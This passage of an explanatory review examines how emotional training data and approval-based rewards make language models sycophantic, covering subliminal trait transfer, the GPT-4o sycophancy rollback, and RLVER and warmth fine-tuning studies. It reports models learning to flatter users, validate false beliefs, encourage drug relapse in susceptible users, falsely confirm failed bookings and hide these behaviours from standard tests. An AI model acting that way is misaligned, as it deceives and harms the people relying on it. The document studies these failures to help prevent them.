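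A developer can use the average to compare datasets and the individual values to find examples worth removing. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that larger shifts along a trait direction were associated with stronger expression of the trait. It also found that models fine-tuned on sycophantic replies in one subject, such as health, became sycophantic in others, such as careers. A developer therefore cannot ignore flattery just because it is confined to a small part of the data.

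The method only detects traits for which someone has found a direction, and the developer has to generate the model's own reply to every message. Fine-tuning also changes activations in ways unrelated to the intended trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 copies of a small Qwen model, each fine-tuned for a different trait. A shift common to all the copies made up about half the length of each copy's change in activations. Traits that were opposites in behaviour did not shift the activations in opposite directions. Of six groups of traits that appeared in behaviour, only empathy also appeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict. The empathy result is mildly encouraging for work on emotional data, though it comes from one small model.

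### Subliminal learning

Some training data can pass on a trait without showing any sign of it, an effect Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning. In their experiment, summarised in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), they gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the animal, then trained a "student" model on the sequences. The student acquired the same preference.

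Their explanation depends on the two models starting with the same weights. Training changes the student's weights to make its output more like the teacher's. If the two began as the same model, changes that bring the student closer to the teacher on numbers also tend to bring it closer on everything else. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) reports an extreme case in which a small network trained on pure noise acquired the ability to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher with the same starting weights.

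*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) connects subliminal learning to trait directions in a model's activations. As a student model trained on numbers from a biased teacher, its activations shifted increasingly along the teacher's trait direction. They barely shifted that way when the same teacher generated the numbers under neutral instructions.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, which suggested that shared weights were necessary. Tang and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of small research models, and found that they are not strictly necessary but make a large difference. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and by how much the typical one of these exceeded its control:

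| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, in 14% of runs and with a median of 2.5 points. Much of the signal can come simply from how often the teacher used each number. When the researchers drew new sequences at random from those frequencies alone, 40–92% of the effect remained in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo.

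For emotional data, hidden transfer matters most when one model writes the training examples for another. GPT-5.1 wrote EchoChat's replies, but the model trained on them was Kimi-Audio, which is unrelated, so hidden transfer was probably weak. GPT-5.1's visible habits, such as how often it validates feelings, are the greater concern, though a filter can look for those. The risk of hidden transfer is larger when a company uses one version of its assistant to write or rewrite data for another version built on the same base model. If the model writing the data was instructed to be warm and has also become sycophantic, deleting its flattering replies might not be enough to keep the sycophancy from passing to the other model.

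It is uncertain how far these results apply to sycophancy, which is much more complex than a favourite animal, but two other findings suggest caution. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference for one colour could also raise a student's preference for related colours, so related traits may transfer together. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that hidden traits can become easier to detect in the student as the amount of model-written data grows. Emotional datasets are growing quickly because developers use models to write them.

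The simplest precaution is to write the data with a model from a different family than the one being trained. Developers can also intervene during training. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that a penalty based on trait directions suppressed hidden transfer while preserving performance on the intended task. This method again requires developers to know which trait to look for.

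To find out whether a trait has transferred, developers have to test the trained student on unrelated prompts and compare it with a control student trained on data from an unbiased version of the same teacher. Comparing the student only with the same model before fine-tuning can mislead. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), students' preferences for animals rose and fell during fine-tuning even when the teacher had no preference, and the preferences that were strongest at the start fluctuated most. Many assistants are already warm before fine-tuning, so some change in their warmth may be unrelated to the data's emotional content.

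## User ratings and rewards as emotional training data

Filtering and rewriting change the examples a model imitates, whereas training with ratings and rewards uses people's reactions to replies the model wrote itself. If a student clicks thumbs-up on a reply calling an exam unfair, the rating shows the developer that the student welcomed the reply, but not whether the reply was right.

### From preferences to rewards

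A reward model has to turn people's choices into scores. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two replies. This is the logistic function of the difference between them. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible, so if 73 of 100 raters choose the soothing reply over the flat one, the soothing reply ends up about 1 point ahead.

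The formula doesn't account for why people chose a reply or how they differ. If 60 raters want agreement and 40 want candour, the agreeable reply scores about 0.4 higher, and the model learns to favour it even for people who want candour.

Developers usually combine several rewards. Suppose the student asks whether the exam was unfair and pastes in the syllabus, which covers every question. An accurate reply acknowledges the disappointment and says that the exam matched the syllabus. A flattering one says that nobody could have passed. The total reward is

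R = q + wa

where q scores accuracy and helpfulness, a is the predicted approval of the user, and w is the weight on approval. Let the accurate reply have q = 2 and a = 0.5, and the flattering one q = 1 and a = 2. The last column puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula:

| Weight on approval (w) | Accurate reply | Flattering reply | Chance that the flattering reply wins |
|---|---|---|---|
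| 0.2 | 2.10 | 1.40 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 44% |
| 1.0 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 62% |

The flattering reply scores higher than the accurate one when w exceeds two-thirds, although neither reply has changed. Over many rounds of reinforcement learning, even a small difference in score can produce a large change in behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar change to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished releasing the updated version on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

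OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to the model's use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

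OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. No test required for release measured sycophancy, and the company's ongoing research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable test and trial results, and it released the model because users liked it.

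The user trial was a poor check on this particular change because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measures reflect user approval, which is much the same quality that the new training signal rewarded, so a model that has learned to win approval should do well in the trial.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to consider an opt-in trial phase. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

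Neither account shows how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and reported no comparison with a model trained without those ratings. The explanation is plausible, but memory or the other changes could have caused part of the shift.

### Why people approve of sycophantic advice

A larger study found the same preference as the user trial. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, affirmed what users had done or planned to do.

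The researchers report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to be an average of percentage-point gaps, because the figures for the three datasets are 48, 51 and 47. In the first dataset, which contained general requests for advice, people affirmed the action 39% of the time and the models 48% more. The second had 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was wrong. The researchers picked only posts whose writers had lost the vote, so the human rate was zero, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In the third, which contained statements describing deception, illegality and other harmful acts, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

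For the advice questions and harmful acts, these rates count only replies that clearly affirmed or rejected the action. The median model gave 885 such replies to 3,027 advice questions. A model that usually avoided taking sides could therefore still have a high rate.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either an affirming or a disapproving reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the two imagined disputes, participants who read the affirming reply were 21% and 28% less willing to do so. In an exploratory analysis of letters to the other person,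 50% of those written after sycophantic replies contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 75% after disapproving ones.

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Training the model on these preferences would have taught it to give the advice that made participants less willing to apologise.

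One of the imagined-dispute experiments also varied tone. Warm, human-like replies and neutral, machine-like replies had similar effects on people's judgements, so the agreement probably mattered more than the friendliness. The effect was stronger for people who saw the adviser as objective. Cody Turner, an ethicist quoted in Parshall's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, has a similar worry about users who see a computer as more objective than a person.

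The experiments had no neutral condition. When the researchers tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from sycophancy making people less willing to apologise and how much from criticism making them more willing. The comparison is still relevant to choosing between two training rewards, because raters also choose between a reply that sides with them and one that does not.

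### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns from approval when some users reward harmful replies. They simulated the users because the experiment would have been unethical with real ones. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with ordinary safety training, in four settings: therapy-like conversations, booking assistance, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

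A thumbs rating applies to one reply, so it doesn't provide the pair of replies that the Bradley-Terry formula compares. The researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from replies marked individually as good or bad. They had the model talk to simulated users, trained it with KTO on the interactions with especially positive or negative ratings, and repeated this until satisfaction stopped rising.

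Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, users wanted to do things such as return to drug use and approved of replies that supported this, so the model learned to encourage it. In the booking setting, users couldn't see the error when the booking tool failed, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

Therapy users are unlikely to all reward bad advice, so the researchers also tried mixed populations. They gave a minority of users traits suggesting that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and made only that minority approve of harmful replies. Even when these users were 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the other 98% appropriately. Any difference the model could detect between the groups served as a cue, even if the users' descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

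The researchers tried two main remedies:

- **Adding safety data.** They mixed standard safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they reduced the harm only slightly. They did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
- **Filtering conversations.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations in which it judged the model's behaviour harmful. The researchers varied the instructions, tried a five-point harm score, and in one version used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

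In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline ones that passed. The filters that other projects apply to emotional data also assess one example at a time, so they could fail in similar ways.

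Tests of sycophancy and toxicity often found no difference between the trained models and the original. When only 2% of users were susceptible, any differences disappeared. A standard test prompt doesn't contain the cue that sets off the behaviour, so a developer would have to look at conversations with the susceptible users.

These experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would happen in a real product. The simulated users rewarded harmful replies far more consistently than real people are likely to, and the researchers concede that their setup for risky-action advice was unrealistic. The targeting also depends on the model having information about the rater. Paid annotators usually reveal little about themselves, so a model trained on their ratings can learn little beyond what pleases them on average.

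### RLVER and its simulated users

RLVER trains a model on a simulated user's final emotion score instead of thumbs ratings, but it has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues compared two reinforcement learning algorithms for this training. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring replies more likely but limits how much each update can change the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model attempt the same scenario several times, here four, and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If four conversations end with rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.55, so training reinforces the first two and discourages the others.

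They also trained versions that wrote a private plan before each reply. All four versions of the Qwen model far exceeded its original 13.3 on the Sentient Benchmark:

| Algorithm | Without a plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 61.7 | 79.2 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 72.0 |

The model's ability in other areas barely declined. The best version scored 76.6 on a mathematics test, down from 77.8 before training. Its replies to distressed users contained more praise and more attempts to identify unspoken feelings, but still little advice. Models trained without a plan tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you".

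A second team has since retested RLVER with newer judges. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, scored the original model and RLVER on the Sentient Benchmark and on EQ-Bench 3, which tests emotional intelligence through role-play and the analysis of transcripts:

| Judge | Sentient Benchmark (original / RLVER) | EQ-Bench 3 (original / RLVER) |
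|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 / 46.5 | 42.5 / 44.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.6 / 53.1 | 43.4 / 44.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9 / 65.0 | 32.1 / 32.0 |

The gain on the Sentient Benchmark holds when a different model acts as judge, so RLVER did more than fit one model's scoring. But it barely changed scores on EQ-Bench 3, so most of what the trained model learned seems specific to satisfying simulated users of this kind.

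Some ways of satisfying such a user are undesirable. Each of RLVER's 500 training users has one of eight hidden goals. Some want help reflecting on their own behaviour or a critical analysis of what went wrong. But 66 believe they did nothing wrong and want the model to agree, and another 57 want sincere praise for what they did. If the model tells one of the 66 that they were partly at fault, it is likely to lower the emotion score and therefore its own reward.

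Wang and colleagues hoped that a wide range of users would prevent the model from exploiting any one preference. They also tried a stricter simulator, which revealed less about its user's needs and accepted 33.1% of the model's attempts at support instead of 52.4%. Models trained with it did worse, even when tested with the same stricter simulator. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak model gets too little useful feedback from such a user. Strictness would not stop a model from exploiting preferences, since a strict user who wants to hear "you did nothing wrong" would still reward the model for saying it.

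### Users who want to be told they are right

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained the same Qwen model with GRPO in RLVER's environment and changed only the share of users who privately wanted validation. RLVER's own share is 24.6%, which matches the combined share of users who want agreement and those who want praise. The other versions used 0%, 12% and 50%.

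They then gave each model 1,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. Readers had found half of the posters to be at fault and the other half not. Two other language models judged whether each reply told the poster they weren't in the wrong and named no fault. A warm reply that named a fault did not normally count as an endorsement, so the measure distinguishes agreeing with the poster from being kind to them.

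The original model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. Training with no validation-seekers left that figure almost unchanged, at 34–36%. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points. The increase was smaller, about 1 point, when a third, more lenient judge was used and only posters who asked for honesty were counted.

Asking for honesty did little to limit the rise in endorsement of posters who were at fault. In some tests, the researchers added a request such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly". Across the models trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of these posters rose by 11 points with the request and 13 without it.

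A model could endorse more people because it has become worse at telling who is at fault, or because it has become readier to endorse anyone. Signal detection theory separates the two:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of blameless posters the model endorses, F is the share of at-fault posters it endorses, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The discrimination d′ is higher when the model treats the two groups more differently. The criterion c is lower when the model endorses people more readily.

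The original model endorsed 61% of blameless posters and 34% of at-fault ones, which gives a discrimination score (d′) of about 0.69 and a criterion (c) of about 0.07. Suppose training raised endorsement of blameless posters to 75% without changing d′. Endorsement of at-fault posters would then rise to about 49%, and c would fall to −0.33. The actual results were close to this pattern. As the share of validation-seekers grew, c fell while d′ stayed level or improved slightly. The models could still tell the two groups apart, but they endorsed both more readily.

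This happened because users' opening messages gave the model only a weak clue about who wanted validation, so agreeing more with everyone was a workable way to earn the reward. When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the result looked much more like that of Williams and colleagues. The model endorsed at least 96% of users who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became more critical of at-fault users with other goals. Hiding information about users therefore prevents the model from targeting those who want validation, but it also leads the model to flatter people who don't.

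Changing the reward did not solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole dialogue by a model that was given neither the hidden goal nor the emotion score. When the share of validation-seekers rose from zero to 50%, endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty still rose by 13 points, compared with 17 under the original reward. The dialogue still included the user's reactions, and a pleased user probably makes a conversation look successful.

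The direct comparison is strong evidence about RLVER's environment, because the models differed only in the users they were trained with. But it mainly covers one small model and one kind of simulator, and it relies on Reddit readers' votes to determine who was at fault. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same rise, but one copy trained without validation-seekers also became somewhat more agreeable.

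The evidence on models that other teams have released is weaker, because each differs from its original version in several ways. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of six usable models endorsed them more often than the original versions did. The increase was only 3 to 6 points for RLVER's GRPO model. It was largest for Kardia-R1, which uses empathy criteria as its reward and whose endorsement rate rose from 30% to 64%. The researchers had predicted an increase in both of their main test cases, but only one clearly showed it.

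### Newer reward designs

Later projects have mostly tried to define good support more precisely. *Echo-N1* (2025) adds a score for empathy to one for sounding human, but neither component is there to check whether the model should agree with the user. Huang and colleagues change the criteria during the conversation, because someone who needs comfort at first may want practical help later. Their method, CARE, scores three kinds of empathy: cognitive, affective (the emotional kind) and "proactive", which means helping people regain the ability to act. The reward is

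r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

where each s is the reply's average score on one kind and the weights, which add up to 1, change with every turn. Suppose a reply scores 0.5 for cognitive empathy, 0.9 for affective and 0.2 for proactive. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 early in a conversation, it earns 0.68. If the user later asks what to do and the weights become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the same reply earns 0.40.

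A separate model sets the weights and writes detailed criteria for each turn. Huang and colleagues trained it on about 1,500 examples from ESConv and another support dataset, then on 2,800 pairs of replies that human annotators had compared. The annotators were judging other people's conversations, so they probably had less reason to favour flattery than the person in the dispute would.

Using CARE in place of RLVER's reward raised Sentient Benchmark scores to between 91 and 99, depending on the judge. EQ-Bench 3 scores rose from 42.5 for the original model to 55.9 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from 32.1 to 37.7 under GPT-5.5. On EMPA, a test of empathy suited to the user's persona, the CARE-trained model's scores varied widely by judge, from 38.4 under GPT-5.5 to 83.5 under Gemini-2.5-Pro and 95.8 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Another DeepSeek model had scored the replies during training, so CARE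 may partly have trained the model to write replies that DeepSeek models rate highly, although Gemini's high score suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

None of these benchmarks tests whether the model tells people when they are wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, EQ-Bench 3 scores showed no relation to the share of validation-seekers, and standard sycophancy tests barely detected the change in the Qwen models. CARE's cognitive criteria include helping users see a situation differently, which could encourage honest disagreement. But its affective criteria reward validating users' feelings, and a model judge might count taking their side as validation. Running CARE on the at-fault Reddit posts, with and without a request for honesty, would show whether it has avoided RLVER's problem.

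## Warmth and factual accuracy

In the experiments on rewards, models became more agreeable because agreement earned a higher score. In a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether something similar happens when a model only learns to imitate a friendlier style. All five of their models made more factual mistakes after training on warmly worded replies, and on average the increase was larger when users were sad or stated a false belief.

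### Warmth, empathy and validation

The researchers define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer positive intent, signalling that the model is trustworthy, friendly and sociable. The idea comes from the stereotype content model in social psychology, in which people judge others on warmth (whether they mean to help or harm) and competence (whether they can act on that intent).

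Warmth is an impression a reply makes on its reader. Empathy concerns the user's feelings, and validation means telling the user that a feeling or belief is reasonable. If a student has to resit an exam, "Lovely to hear from you! Let's sort out that resit together" is warm but shows no grasp of how the student feels. "Is it the mark that bothers you, or what your family said?" shows cognitive empathy in a fairly neutral tone. "Anyone would be upset by that" validates a feeling, while "the exam was unfair" validates a belief.

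The Oxford experiment tested these qualities together, so it can't show which of them caused the errors. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the preprint of the study, includes the instructions given to GPT-4o for rewriting replies, which were to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, express empathy, offer reassurance and validate feelings.

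### Perceived warmth at five levels of validation

If people experienced flattery as warmth, it would be hard to build a warm model that wasn't sycophantic. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, tested how people perceive replies that support a user to different degrees:

| Level | How the reply treats the user's view |
|---|---|
| Critical | Questions or criticises it |
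| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes it |
| Affirmative | Supports it to a limited, socially appropriate extent |
| Sycophantic | Sides with the user and praises them |
| Hyper-sycophantic | Endorses it completely, with effusive flattery |

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote scenarios about work and personal conflicts, with replies at each level, and three specialists in human-computer interaction reviewed them. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales, including ones for how warm, friendly and sincere the AI seemed. After removing inattentive participants, Yu and Rau had 501 responses about personal conflicts and 502 about work conflicts.

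Perceived sycophancy rose with each level, especially between affirmative and sycophantic replies. Perceived warmth was lowest for critical replies and generally peaked for affirmative ones, then fell as flattery increased. Trust and perceived competence also fell once replies became sycophantic. In personal conflicts about relationships, however, hyper-sycophantic replies seemed warmer again. Yu and Rau suggest that people may take strong validation as emotional support in such cases.

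Adding flattery usually makes a reply seem less warm. Part of the decline may come from the warmth scale, which included sincerity, because effusive praise tends to sound insincere. Participants were also reading about invented conflicts, and someone in a real quarrel might be less put off by flattery. In the *Science* experiments on sycophantic advice, people preferred the flattering replies, but the alternative was disapproval, and Yu and Rau's participants found critical replies the least warm.

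Yu and Rau also had ten recent models reply to 20 real conflicts and then rate all the replies, including their own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest for sycophancy, while GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 scored highest, each averaging above 4.30. Personal conflicts drew more sycophantic replies than work conflicts, but the personal ones came from a Reddit forum for rants and the work ones from earlier research, so differences in how people wrote may explain some of the gap.

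### Training five models to be warmer

The Oxford Internet Institute researchers began with about 100,000 ShareGPT conversations. They removed unsafe content and sorted the rest by type: factual, creative, technical, advice, refusals and other. They then sampled equally from each type so that the models would not become warm only in one type, such as creative writing, or lose the ability to refuse harmful requests. This left 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite every reply in a warmer style, instructing it to preserve the exact meaning and accuracy.

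The researchers checked the rewrites by comparing a random sample of 50 with the originals, which is a small sample for an experiment about accuracy. Even if all 50 were faithful, up to about 6% of the rewrites, or some 220 replies, could plausibly contain mistakes.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on the new replies, using LoRA for all but GPT-4o. Warmth rose sharply over the first two epochs (complete passes through the data) and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with the version fine-tuned for two epochs.

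### The SocioT warmth score

To measure warmth across thousands of replies, the researchers used SocioT, a set of scores that Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, introduced. The warmth score measures whether a text sounds more like something a friend would say or something a stranger would say:

T(s) = log [P₊(s) / P₋(s)]

Here, s is the first 300 characters of the reply. P₊(s) is the sum of the probabilities that GPT-2, an early language model, gives to s after a phrase that names a warm speaker ("The friend said", or the same with lover, mentor or idol). P₋(s) is the same sum for cold speakers (stranger, enemy, examiner and dictator). The calculation runs 100 times to reduce noise. A reply that is three times as probable with the warm speakers as with the cold ones scores log 3, or about 1.1, and one that is half as probable scores about −0.7.

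People's judgements broadly support the score. Four annotators labelled texts as warm or cold with at least moderate agreement (Fleiss' kappa above 0.4), and the texts they called warm scored higher on average. In the Oxford study, people also confirmed that the fine-tuned models seemed warmer than the originals.

But the score doesn't take the user's message into account, so a reply gets credit for sounding like a friend whether or not it suits the situation. It also mainly reflects how a reply opens. The warm models' answers in the main tests averaged 734 characters, and the score would cover less than half of an answer that long.

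### Errors on plain and emotional questions

The researchers tested accuracy with 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, which they reworded as questions about a relative), and 125 questions on disinformation and conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the answers. Two of the researchers also marked a sample of 235, and one agreed with GPT-4o on 90% of them and the other on 86%.

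Some of the warm models' answers were plainly wrong. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) describes a user who thought Hitler had escaped to Argentina. The original model corrected the user, while the warm one said that many people believed this and that declassified documents supported it. In an example from the preprint, the warm GPT-4o was asked which war had the most casualties without US involvement. It named the Second World War, then added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

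Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that controlled for the model and the task.

The researchers then added a sentence or two to each question, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", to see whether the gap between warm and original models changed:

| Addition to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
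|---|---|
| None | 7.43 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| The user's relationship with the model | 6.55 |
| Admiration for the model (one kind of relationship) | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly. The averages also hide large differences between models, which appear in the breakdown by Ibrahim and colleagues:

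| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 | 12.96 | 5.24 | 15.06 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.76 | 11.45 | 4.48 | 10.18 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.11 | 9.15 | 13.37 | 13.90 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 9.69 | 20.84 | 13.16 | 27.54 |
| GPT-4o | 4.09 | 2.27 | 6.80 | 6.90 |

Sadness widened the gap for Qwen and both Llama models but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. So the same training may or may not make another model do worse with sad users.

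This breakdown also helps explain why the abstract of the *Nature* paper says that error rates rose by "10 to 30" percentage points when the main average is 7.43. The gaps range from 0.25 to 27.54 points across all combinations of model and added text. Only about a third reach 10, and most of those are from Mistral-Small and Qwen, so the abstract's range describes the larger gaps much better than the typical one.

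The press release by Rocher and colleagues adds to the confusion by saying that warm chatbots made 10 to 30 *per cent* more mistakes. If a model's error rate rises from 20% to 30%, it rises by 10 percentage points, but the model makes 50% more mistakes. The average relative increase across the four tasks was 60.3%.

### Separating sycophancy from ordinary error

A warm model that gives a wrong answer to a user with a false belief may be agreeing with the user, or it may have got the question wrong anyway. To separate the two, the researchers asked each question with and without the false belief. Suppose that both versions of a model answer the same 100 questions twice:

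| | Wrong without the false belief | Wrong with the false belief | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20 | 26 | 6 |
| Warm model | 27 | 40 | 13 |
| Difference | 7 | 14 | 7 |

The original model gets 20 questions wrong without any prompting. These errors are not evidence of sycophancy, and subtracting them from its total when users state a false belief leaves 6 errors due to the user's belief. Subtracting the warm model's own unprompted errors from its total leaves 13. When users state a false belief, the warm model makes 14 more errors than the original, 7 from its lower accuracy on plain questions and 7 from greater sycophancy. These are net figures, because a few answers may also change from wrong to right.

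The same calculation makes the study's result for sycophancy look smaller. In the preprint's regression, which covers all the added contexts, warm models' error rates were 7.60 points higher when users did not state a false belief and 10.98 points higher when they did. The 3.38-point difference shows that warmth training increased sycophancy, but more than two-thirds of the 11-point gap was ordinary error that would have occurred even if users had not stated a false belief.

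### Four checks on the cause

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so the Oxford Internet Institute researchers ran four further tests. To check for a general loss of ability, they first compared the warm and original models on GSM8K (mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions). Scores were similar, except that Llama-3.1-8B fell by 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. These results make general damage or weakened safeguards unlikely explanations for the larger models' errors. They are less conclusive about accuracy in conversation, because multiple-choice questions leave little room for habits learned from friendly chat.

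The second check tested whether the warm models made more errors because their answers were shorter. Their answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, and GPT-4o was told to mark an answer correct if any part of it matched the right one, which gives longer answers more chances. Adjusting for length reduced the error added by warmth training only slightly, from 7.43 points to 6.99.

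The third check was to fine-tune Qwen, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They were lower than the warm models' error rates in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. This is the strongest of the four checks because it rules out the possibility that any fine-tuning on these conversations would have caused the same loss of accuracy.

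Comparing warm and cold replies doesn't show that warmth alone was responsible, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The replies differ in more than warmth, and a direct, concise style may itself help a model answer factual questions. That could mask any loss of accuracy caused by training on the conversations themselves. Neither version kept the original wording. Shi and colleagues later added a control that did, which led them to attribute the loss of accuracy to distribution shift.

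Finally, the researchers left the weights of three models unchanged and put the warmth instructions in the system prompt. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama-3.1-70B, so the effect doesn't require fine-tuning, though the losses were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. A warm style doesn't always make a model less accurate, since in the preprint the warm prompt improved Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on plain questions by 4.4 points, averaged across tasks.

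### Possible explanations

The researchers offer two explanations but don't test either. One is that warmth and honesty often conflict in human writing. People tell white lies and soften hard truths to protect a relationship, so a model that learns to write like a close friend may also learn to avoid contradicting people. This explanation fits the larger accuracy losses with sad users in three of the models, but it fits the errors on plain trivia questions less well, because in those questions the user had given no opinion to contradict.

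The other explanation is that raters reward warmth over correctness during preference training, and that warmth fine-tuning amplifies what the model learned from them. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky found some evidence against this. Across several large preference datasets, people tended to choose less human-like replies, and human-like tone correlated strongly with warmth. But those datasets cover all kinds of requests, and people may choose differently when they are upset. A better test would be to repeat the warmth fine-tuning on a model that has had no preference training.

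If the first explanation is right, better training examples might help. The researchers suggest training on "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung, 2026) proposes designing data around less agreeable personas.

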